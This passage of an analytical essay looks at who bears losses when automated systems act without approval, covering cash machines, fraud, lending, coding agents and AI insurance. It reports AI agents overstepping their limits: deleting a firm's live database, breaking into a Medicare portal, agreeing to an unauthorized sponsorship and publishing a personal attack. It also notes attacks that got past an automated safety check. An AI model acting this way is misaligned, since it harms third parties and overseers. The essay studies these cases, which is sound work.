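Banks in Britain and the United States had cash machines by the end of the 1960s. A machine pays out without a clerk's approval, so somebody has to bear the loss if a customer denies making a withdrawal.

Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* compares how the two countries dealt with this. British banks maintained that no one could withdraw money without the customer's own card and PIN, so anyone who complained must be lying, mistaken or the victim of a friend or relative. But bank employees could also steal cards and PINs. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, an earlier survey of cash-machine fraud, estimates that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day.

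A British police constable named Munden returned from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he didn't remember making. After he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The bank's technical witness had written the system 20 years earlier and still ran it. The bank had also not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The court convicted Munden anyway, but he later won his appeal.

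In the United States, a judge ruled in *Judd v. Citibank* that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could prove otherwise. American banks then had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could show that the customer was attempting fraud. British bankers predicted a flood of false claims under such a rule, but dishonest customers cost each American bank only about $15,000 a year.

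British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software and used cameras at cash machines in high-risk cities. Anderson concluded that the British hardware served mainly to help banks win disputes. He later reported in *Why Information Security is Hard* that British, Norwegian and Dutch banks had become careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) credits the economist Hal Varian with explaining this as moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the loss.

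The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Anderson advised in several of these disputes and the countries' banks differed in other ways. It is still good evidence that liability affects how well a bank guards its machines. It does little to show that liability decides whether banks automate, because both countries had cash machines before the 1980 American ruling and banks kept using them under both sets of rules.

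Card fraud is closer to what the claim predicts. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card purchases to $50, so the bank bears most of the losses from fraud its software misses and saves its own money when the software stops a thief. But a wrong block can leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel room, and the bank bears only part of that harm. Victims of identity theft also lose time disputing charges and replacing accounts, as the Chicago Fed's *An examination of the fraud liability shift* points out.

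Banks have less reason to stop payments that a scammer persuades the customer to make, because the customer usually bears the loss. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore divided 2023 reports to the FBI by who usually pays. Victims reported losing $628 million (about $1,600 per report) to crimes for which banks or other intermediaries are usually liable, and $11.5 billion (about $38,000 per report) to crimes for which they usually aren't.

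Moore attributes this to incentives, but some of the gap must come from differences between the kinds of crime. Fake company invoices, which are in the second group, can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. People whose bank has refunded them may also not bother to tell the FBI. And a payment the customer typed in personally looks normal, so it is harder for software to catch.

Moore's own experience better illustrates the incentive. After paying a fraudulent $789.99 request on PayPal, he opened a dispute through the company's automated system. PayPal closed it 18 minutes later because he had authorized the payment himself. PayPal didn't suggest that he contact his bank, although the payment didn't clear for more than another day and the bank might have stopped it.

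### Automated advice and lending today

An automated adviser asks about a client's goals and tolerance for risk, chooses a mix of funds and keeps adjusting it without asking the client to approve each trade. The client takes nearly all the gains and losses, while the adviser usually charges a percentage of the account. For example, a fee of 0.25% a year on a $10,000 account is $25.

American advisers must act in their clients' interest, but clients generally can't recover money just because the market fell. An adviser's interests also don't always match the client's. In 2022, Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over its automated adviser. The SEC said Schwab had kept part of clients' portfolios in cash without properly disclosing the cost to them, and made money by lending the cash out. The software had worked as Schwab intended, so better accuracy would not have helped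 the clients.

JPMorgan's arrangement continues this division in 2026, with clients bearing the losses from its AI agent. The broker must still enforce the market-access rule's limits on trades that reach an American exchange, but those limits don't protect clients from bad investments.

Consumer lending is a clearer exception to the claim, because highly automated lending has grown there without one company bearing all the losses. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 needed no human involvement. Banks and other investors bear the defaults on most of those loans. Upstart still loses business if its predictions are poor, as it did when rising interest rates made investors cautious in 2022.

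### Data, feedback and reversible mistakes

Digital records made all four uses in the table possible, but they can't explain why advice came so late. Share prices were available to computers decades before 2010, and the standard mathematics for balancing risk and return dates from 1952. Following a fixed mix of funds is also much easier than trying to outguess other traders. The claim explains the delay better than technical ease does, although a simpler explanation is that advisers needed cheap funds and online accounts before they could make money from small savers.

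Fast feedback helps explain why trading was automated early. A trading firm can learn within seconds whether it bought too high, change its software and try again, while a mortgage lender may wait years for a default. FICO scores aim to predict repayment trouble over two years, and Freddie Mac researchers found that they lose about a quarter of their predictive power over three to five years. Lenders still automated approvals despite the slow feedback.

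The ease of undoing mistakes explains the order less well. A bank can release a wrongly blocked card payment after a text message, but a trading firm may be unable to cancel its trades. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to get rid of most of its other unwanted positions at a loss. If reversibility were the main factor, card blocking should have come well before automated trading. Firms seem to have accepted irreversible trading mistakes because each one was usually small, but Knight's added up when it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

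## Which AI agents are allowed to act unsupervised first?

An AI agent built on a language model works towards a goal in steps, such as searching, running code or sending a message, and uses each result to choose the next step. The same model can edit a company's software or answer its customers, so comparing agents in different jobs keeps the technology more constant than comparing a haul truck with a robotaxi.

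| Use | How much runs without human approval | Who gains | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own code | A quarter of interactive sessions with one popular agent start with permission checks off | The firm | The firm; its customers if a live system fails |
| Research inside AI companies | At Anthropic, an automated check is the default for coding work | The AI company | The AI company; outsiders if the agent reaches their systems |
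| Answering customers | Most replies go out unreviewed | The firm; customers who get a quick, correct answer | Customers; the firm if they claim successfully |
| Medicine | A few narrow tasks | Developer, clinic and patient | The patient; whoever is liable |
| Law | A lawyer remains responsible for court filings | Lawyer and client | The client; the lawyer if a court imposes a penalty |

Customer service chatbots and a medical system worked without supervision years before coding agents, which now do the most unsupervised work.

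### The approve button

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 study by Anthropic, which found that software engineering made up nearly half of what agents did on its platform. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without their approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-hosting site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025.

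Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, but many people had stopped reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for individuals and small teams. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

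Anthropic compared this check with human reviewers by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own code might do better. But data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in and Anthropic sells the product, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, the manual approval that coding agents have lost seems to have prevented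 little harm.

People have kept more control over plans and finished work than over single actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. At Adobe, agents build pricing and promotional pages without interruption, and engineers then review the result. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

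Large organizations got the new default later than individuals did because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review it. These organizations have more to lose from a bad command, and their administrators have the authority to refuse the change. Technical ease can't explain the delay, because the agent and the code are much the same in a two-person start-up and a multinational.

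### What checking costs and who pays for it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain supervision with two costs. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it keeps falling. The cost of verifying the result is

*reviewer's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ reviewer's experience*

Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 2. If a test exposes a mistake within six minutes, verification costs $5. If the mistake takes 160 hours to appear, verification costs $8,000. The reviewer doesn't spend all that time checking, but Catalini and colleagues count the whole period because the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome.

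In the model, a firm uses an agent wherever the agent is cheaper than a person. It pays to have the work verified only if that costs less than its safety budget. So when agents are cheap and verification is expensive, the firm uses agents without verifying their work. The safety budget depends on how much of the harm the firm expects to pay for.

The model's condition for the best amount of checking is

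*κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × ∂s/∂V*

The left side is the cost of a little more checking effort, *v*. On the right, ϑ is the fraction of the harm that the deployer bears, τ measures how closely the agents' actions match what people intended, *L* is the amount of work the agents do, and the last term is how much the verified share of that work, *s*, rises with total checking effort, *V*. A deployer that bears half the harm counts only half the benefit of each check, so it stops checking sooner.

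In an invented example, an unchecked agent does $80,000 of harm a year. Checking a share *v* of its actions prevents the same share of the harm and costs $50,000 × *v*². The cost rises faster than the share checked because the firm starts with the actions that are easiest to check.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Actions it checks | Cost of checking | Remaining harm | Firm's total cost | Society's total cost |
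|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | $32,000 | $16,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 50% | 40% | $8,000 | $48,000 | $32,000 | $56,000 |
| 10% | 8% | $320 | $73,600 | $7,680 | $73,920 |
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

If the agent saved $40,000 a year, a firm that bore all of the harm wouldn't use it, while one that bore half would use it and check less than half of the agent's actions. This supports the loss-shedding view.

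The formula fits this example because each firm's checks prevent harm from its own agent. It fits less well with the paper's own argument, in which checking is a public good that produces tools and knowledge for everybody. The model has so many deployers that none can noticeably change the total amount of checking, so a deployer would gain nothing from its own checking and would do none, even if it bore all the harm it caused. The prediction that checking falls with ϑ is therefore sound for checks that protect the deployer's own work, but not for shared safety research.

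Catalini and his co-authors illustrate the model with past failures, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, but don't test its main prediction. Testing it would require comparing firms that use similar agents but face different liability. The closest evidence comes from other machines, such as the cash machines that British banks guarded carelessly when customers bore the losses.

Some of the model's other predictions have been partly tested. Agents have spread furthest in software, where people can often check results quickly, but its authors already knew this when they built the model. Anthropic's experiment supports their view that human checking can't keep up as agents do more. It gives less support to their warning that an AI checker will share the blind spots of the AI it checks, because the automated check did far better than people. But the dangerous commands in that experiment were obvious.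 When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the automated check, the check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither test would reveal a blind spot that its designers hadn't thought of.

### When an agent damages its owner's systems

The model predicts that a firm will carefully check agents that work on its own code if it bears the losses they cause. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

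When an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company lost a service it needed to stay in business. The deletion also removed months of data that rental businesses relied on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. These businesses had a contract with PocketOS but hadn't chosen the agent. The agent came from Cursor and ran on an Anthropic model, and Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, publicly blamed failures by his suppliers. Railway later recovered the data, so the final loss was much smaller than it first appeared.

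A similar accident outside software had a more concentrated effect. An AI agent reportedly erased a television show's finished season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Someone had given it access to the production server. The show's makers lost months of work, and its broadcaster had nothing to air.

Firms seem to absorb much of the damage when their agents delete things, but this didn't make either owner careful enough. An owner can bear a huge loss and still fail to limit what its software is allowed to do, as Knight Capital did. Once customers depend on the system, they bear some of the losses too. An agent editing a copy of the code that nobody uses yet is much more like the truck in its owner's mine than an agent with access to the live database is.

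### Unreleased models inside AI companies

An AI company that uses its own unreleased model for research is the developer, deployer and user at the same time. It keeps nearly all of the gains, including faster research and a lead over its competitors. Anthropic runs the automated check by default on all of its staff's work with Claude Code. In one case, the check stopped an agent from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors, which would have been Anthropic's own loss. In another, an agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed.

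An internal agent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did affect an outside organization. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that on June 19, 2026, an agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

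The direct harm seems to have been small. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and was breached on July 18. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

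OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but it didn't email Services Australia until September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

Services Australia was a third party that couldn't object, because it didn't know the agent was there. Its security staff had to investigate the breach and repair the weakness, and the government set up a taskforce. OpenAI suffered some damage to its reputation and may face a stricter Australian AI law in 2027. But the agency learned of the breach only because OpenAI looked for it and reported it. If only the deployer can discover the harm, how much of the loss it bears depends partly on its own honesty.

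Other outsiders besides Medicare were affected. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists breaches at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at the cloud company Modal. It is hard to know how common such cases are. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to anyone.

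AI companies could keep more of their models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees at the two companies doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

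The Medicare breach supports Anthropic's reply. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but it doesn't stop the company's own agents from damaging other people's systems. It also takes away customers' chance to decline to use the model. Internal use is a weak example of a single owner going first, because the company keeps the gains and needs few people's permission but doesn't bear all of the losses. Internal use would also come first under almost any explanation, since a model has to exist inside the company before anyone else can use it.

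### Agents that deal with other people

A company that puts a chatbot on its website rarely has a person approve each reply, because much of the chatbot's value is in answering instantly. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month. The company saves staff time, but a customer who gets a wrong answer may lose money.

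In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay for a wrong answer from its chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, so the airline refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

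California has since ruled out a similar defence. Under its law AB 316, no one who developed, modified or used an AI system can escape liability just because the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The law doesn't settle how the developer and the user should divide the loss.

Even under a rule like the one in Moffatt's case, a company may bear only a small part of the harm. Suppose that one misled customer in 20 pursues a claim and wins C$812. The company expects to pay about C$41 for each C$651 loss, or 6%. In the model, a company with so little at stake would check hardly anything, though complaints and lost customers could give it more reason to. Moffatt's exchange took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so unsupervised answers to customers came before today's coding agents. This order fits the loss-shedding view better than the claim, but most of these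 mistakes are small, which would make early deployment attractive to any company.

As with loans, a chatbot that wrongly refuses a refund mostly harms the customer. But if it promises a refund that isn't due, the company may have to pay, so the company has more reason to have staff approve generous offers than refusals.

When an agent works for an individual, the user can be left with the loss. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, but the organizers threatened to bar him, so he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao suggests that courts use the record of the conversation to determine where an agent exceeded what its user authorized. This man had authorized the agent to arrange meetings, but not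 to agree to a major sponsorship.

### Medicine and law

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, an autonomous AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It decides whether a patient should see a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images. In a trial that enrolled 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

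The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's decisions when clinics use it as intended. This removes an obstacle for family doctors, who usually can't check the result themselves and would have little reason to risk a lawsuit over it. The company earns money from the tests and pays for the mistakes, which is close to what the claim describes. Accepting liability may have helped the system start early, but it wasn't enough to make it common. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of eye test in a large set of American insurance records covering more than five years.

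A trial that Utah began in January 2026 is a closer match to today's agents than IDx-DR, which does one narrow task and isn't a language model. In the trial, a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone. The trial needed a temporary exemption from state rules, like those in the regulatory sandboxes discussed earlier, so regulatory permission mattered as well as liability.

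In law, a person usually has to take responsibility for the result, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. The court fined them $5,000. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and the lawyers had their money and reputations at stake. The model of Catalini and his co-authors would predict that the lawyers would check, so it doesn't account for people who trust a convincing answer too much.

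### Is code just easier to test?

Programmers can run tests in seconds, and most keep old versions of their code so they can undo a bad change. Those advantages could explain why agents do so much unsupervised coding, regardless of who owns the code. This is the strongest rival explanation, and much of the reasoning behind the model also supports it, because quick feedback makes an agent's work easy to check.

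Tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. Catalini and his co-authors describe code that passes every test but contains a security weakness that nobody notices until much later. Outside software, too, how easily an agent's work can be checked doesn't fully predict whether the agent is supervised. Lawyers can't hand responsibility for a filing to an agent, even though legal citations are easy to check. IDx-DR reads retinas without a clinician's interpretation, even though a family doctor can't easily check its reading.

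Separating the effect of testing from that of ownership requires comparing cases where the job is the same but a different person bears the loss. Yao describes a case that comes close. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent had submitted code to the project and, after the maintainer rejected it, had published a personal attack on the maintainer. The operator had let the agent find bugs, submit changes and write blog posts, and hadn't reviewed the attack before it appeared.

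The operator, who stood to lose little from bad code or an unfair post, left the agent unsupervised. The maintainer, whose project would have suffered from bad code, insisted that a human make the decision. Both could test the code equally easily. This is only one case, based on the maintainer's account, but it is what the loss-shedding view predicts and the opposite of what the claim predicts.

When firms use agents on their own code, they can test the agents' work and they own the code the agents change. Both favour autonomy, and the available figures can't separate their effects. But neither explains why people should still approve high-stakes changes to live systems, as Anthropic recommends, because the firm owns both the live system and the test copy and can run the same tests on each. A mistake in the live system does more damage, and more of that damage reaches customers.

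## Can insurance or contracts replace a single owner of gains and losses?

Rio Tinto can repair a wrecked truck from its own funds, which is known as self-insurance. A small company whose AI agent destroys a customer's records may not survive the loss. If it could pay an insurer a modest premium to take on the risk, it could deploy the agent nearly as readily as a company with large reserves. Cheap insurance would therefore weaken the claim that autonomy depends on one party being able to take both the gains and the losses.

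Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, express this as a condition. Letting an agent work alone is acceptable when

*expected benefit > premium + cost of controls + remaining risk*

An insured AI agent is worth using if it saves a company more than the combined cost of the premium, controls such as human review of dangerous actions, and the risk the policy doesn't cover. Suppose an agent saves $30,000 a year but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The premium is $14,000, controls cost $6,000, and the company would pay $3,000 to be rid of the remaining risk. The total is $23,000, so the agent is worth using. If the premium rose to $22,000, the total would be $31,000 and the agent would no longer be worth using.

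### What insurers need

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives six conditions for insuring a risk, condensed from a 1982 list. Losses should be accidental, and the insurer should be able to estimate their frequency and size. One customer's loss shouldn't make another's more likely. The largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be worthwhile for both sides. Customers shouldn't cause losses on purpose or become careless once insured.

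To estimate losses, an insurer needs a history of comparable cases. Car insurers have one, which is why Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, but there is hardly any such history for AI agents. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, describing "very limited claim activity to date" in October 2026. A low number of claims might mean that agents are safe, or that nobody's policy covers the damage.

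Cases are also hard to compare because the same model can summarize documents for one customer and move money for another. Xu and his co-authors assume in their simulations that an agent puts an average of $2,000 of assets at risk when a customer only lets it read files, and $250,000 when a customer uses it in financial operations.

### When one fault reaches every customer

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, and the losses are independent. Claims average $1,000 per customer per year, and the insurer can predict that average more accurately as it signs up more customers. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update to a model they all use costs every customer $100,000.

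| Number of customers | Typical deviation from the expected claim per customer, independent losses | The same, with a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $995 | $9,900 |
| 10,000 | $99 | $9,850 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $9,850 |

Adding customers barely reduces an insurer's risk per customer when they share a fault. Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*D*², where *q* is the probability of the shared fault and *D* is how much it raises the average claim. An insurer charging 10,000 customers $2,500 each would collect $25 million and owe $1 billion after a bad update. With a million customers, it would collect $2.5 billion and owe $100 billion, still enough to cover only a fortieth of the claims.

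This problem is serious for AI because many companies build on the same few models. Leung and colleagues consider it the clearest new difficulty that AI creates for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price a developer's mistake that hits many at once. If a shared software fault stopped a mining company's trucks, the company would bear only its own losses, while an insurer that covered every mine using the software would face all of their losses together.

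Insurers can limit their losses by setting low coverage limits, excluding some risks or buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurers may also face many claims at once if they cover several insurers whose customers use the same model. Governments can cover the largest losses, as some do for nuclear accidents.

### What insurers excluded and sold in late 2026

General liability policies pay when a company injures other people or damages their property. Until 2026, most of them didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", because a policy might cover an AI accident that nobody considered when setting the premium. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising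 out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Its definition covers systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

The other two exclusions are narrower. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel, and CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for a company's products and finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

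According to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use these exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states by the middle of the year. These are records of filings, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, despite the article's title. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings are probably a prelude to using the exclusions.

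An AI exclusion can affect a claim even where AI played a small part in an accident. Rosanes gives the example of a company that uses AI to investigate workplace incidents. If the AI's output contributed to a later injury, the insurer might refuse the claim. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

Other insurers have started selling the cover that these exclusions remove:

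- Armilla, whose policies Lloyd's of London underwriters back, offers up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model. It covers agents' mistakes and damage to other people's property.
- Testudo offers American companies up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*.
- Cowbell introduced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses in November 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it covers both a business's own losses and claims against it, including when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval.
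- Munich Re has insured buyers against models whose accuracy declines since 2018, and AXA XL also sells cover for some AI risks.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, following a similar move by Beazley, according to McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.

Cyber insurers haven't settled how their policies apply to agents. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, partly because it is unclear whether an agent that breaks into a system on its own counts as an attacker. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

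The new policies don't fully replace the old cover. Cowbell sells its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that a state fund won't pay customers' claims if the insurer fails. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no admitted product was available to replace the cover that the exclusions removed. The limits are also small compared with the worst losses. Armilla's $25 million limit would have covered about 5% of Knight Capital's loss.

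Leung and his co-authors compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some insurers concentrate on declining accuracy and others on false outputs, copyright or autonomous machines. The comparison relied mostly on public descriptions, including advertising, so it shows what insurers say they cover, which may be more than they would pay for.

### Have exclusions delayed any deployments?

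If insurance matters to deployers, losing it should make them wait, add supervision or keep the AI on their own systems. There is little evidence that this has happened. The closest is a web page where Armilla asks companies whether they have "a deal waiting on proof of AI coverage". This suggests that some customers demand insurance before they sign a contract. But the page is an advertisement, and it doesn't identify any deployment that was delayed or any exclusion that caused a delay.

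Many companies may not have noticed that insurers are excluding AI risks. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to provide insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that most companies haven't bought AI policies and many have lost cover anyway. A company that doesn't know about an exclusion can't take it into account when deciding whether to deploy.

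Coding agents also spread rapidly while insurers were filing the exclusions. This is only weak evidence that cover doesn't matter, because general liability insurance wouldn't usually pay a company for deleting its own database. Insurers generally change policies at renewal, so a better test would compare similar companies that renew at different times of the year and check whether those that lost cover first were slower to let AI deal with outsiders.

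### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and his co-authors propose that insurers price each job an agent does, using the customer's situation, the type of task and a record of the agent's actions, called a trace. The method scores each action's risk mainly by how hard the action is to undo, how much it could affect and how clearly the records could show that the agent caused the damage. An action that changes nothing scores zero, however uncertain the agent is.

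In one of their examples, a coding agent repairs a program and then changes a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. The change to the database causes most of the risk, since the agent hasn't tried it on a copy first. Their formula puts the chance of a failure at 22.1% and the average loss at $6,453, with $29,200 at stake. The insurer also needs money for unusually bad outcomes, so it charges

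*premium = 1.05 × average loss + 0.3 × tail loss + $50*

The tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is about $18,327, which makes the premium roughly $12,324. The paper assumes that a review costs a typical coding customer $80, so a review would pay for itself if it prevented a little over 1% of the average loss. An insurer using this method would therefore often require human approval for the most dangerous step and let the agent do the rest alone.

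The paper's largest improvement in pricing was on synthetic data. In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per job, and pricing by customer, task and trace reduced the error to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and subsidized some financial users by up to $55,000. If the low-risk customers then left, the insurer would have to raise the price for everyone else.

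These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The simulation used the same hidden risk of failure both to generate the agent's actions and to calculate the expected loss, so the actions were bound to reveal a lot about the loss. Predictions on 5,000 real coding records were much less accurate. The risk score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

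The result for controls comes from 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. Stopping an agent for review or restricting it when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the tail loss by 72%, to $3,069, and required intervention in 18.8% of jobs. A simpler rule, to intervene whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, required intervention in 25.7% of jobs and left a tail loss of $5,018. Better pricing alone didn't reduce the tail loss, because a premium changes who pays for damage but doesn't prevent it.

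The researchers assigned the dollar losses in this test by rule rather than taking them from insurance claims, and they also assumed how much damage an intervention would prevent. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the logic of the rules but can't confirm the amounts. The assumption about reviews is especially important because most human testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If reviewers in real companies are no better, the reduction could be much smaller than 72%.

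Accurate prices also wouldn't keep an insurer solvent. In another simulation, premiums covered claims and running costs in only 23.8% of cases when the insurer added 0.3 times the tail loss to the premium, as in the database example. Adding the full tail loss raised that to 79.8%, but made insurance too expensive for many customers. Only 51.5% of the simulated deployments were worthwhile at that price without controls, and 67.5% with the best controls.

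Xu and his co-authors conclude that an insurer can price coverage for an agent only if the agent has a defined role, with fixed tasks, limited permissions and comparable records. The more ways there are to describe what an agent might do, the more records the insurer needs, and no suitable records exist for an agent that is free to set its own goals. The agents easiest to insure would therefore be like haul trucks on a mapped site, though several companies, rather than a single owner, could share the gains and losses.

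### What contracts leave with the customer

A contract can move a loss without an insurer. Developers often disclaim consequential damages, such as sales missed because of a failure. They may also cap their liability, for instance at the fees a customer paid in the past year. An indemnity from the developer instead shifts some of the customer's losses to the developer.

In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the product's built-in safeguards. Microsoft is a sensible party to bear this risk because it knows more than its customers about how it built the product. But the promise wouldn't help a customer whose agent deleted a database.

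Suppose an agent wipes a hotel group's booking system. Repairs cost $100,000, and the hotels lose $300,000 in sales. Guests lose $200,000 and recover only $40,000 of it from the hotels. The developer, which charges $50,000 a year, is at fault. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Hotel group bears | Insurer pays | Guests bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer covers all of the hotels' losses | $440,000 | $0 | $0 | $160,000 |
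| Disclaimer and cap of one year's fees | $50,000 | $390,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| Same contract, plus AI insurance with a $25,000 deductible | $50,000 | $25,000 | $365,000 | $160,000 |
| Same contract, but the insurance excludes AI losses | $50,000 | $390,000 | $0 | $160,000 |

A copyright indemnity would change none of these figures. Neither the contract nor the insurance reduces the guests' $160,000, because an insurer pays only what its customer loses or legally owes, which excludes any loss to strangers that the hotels can ignore.

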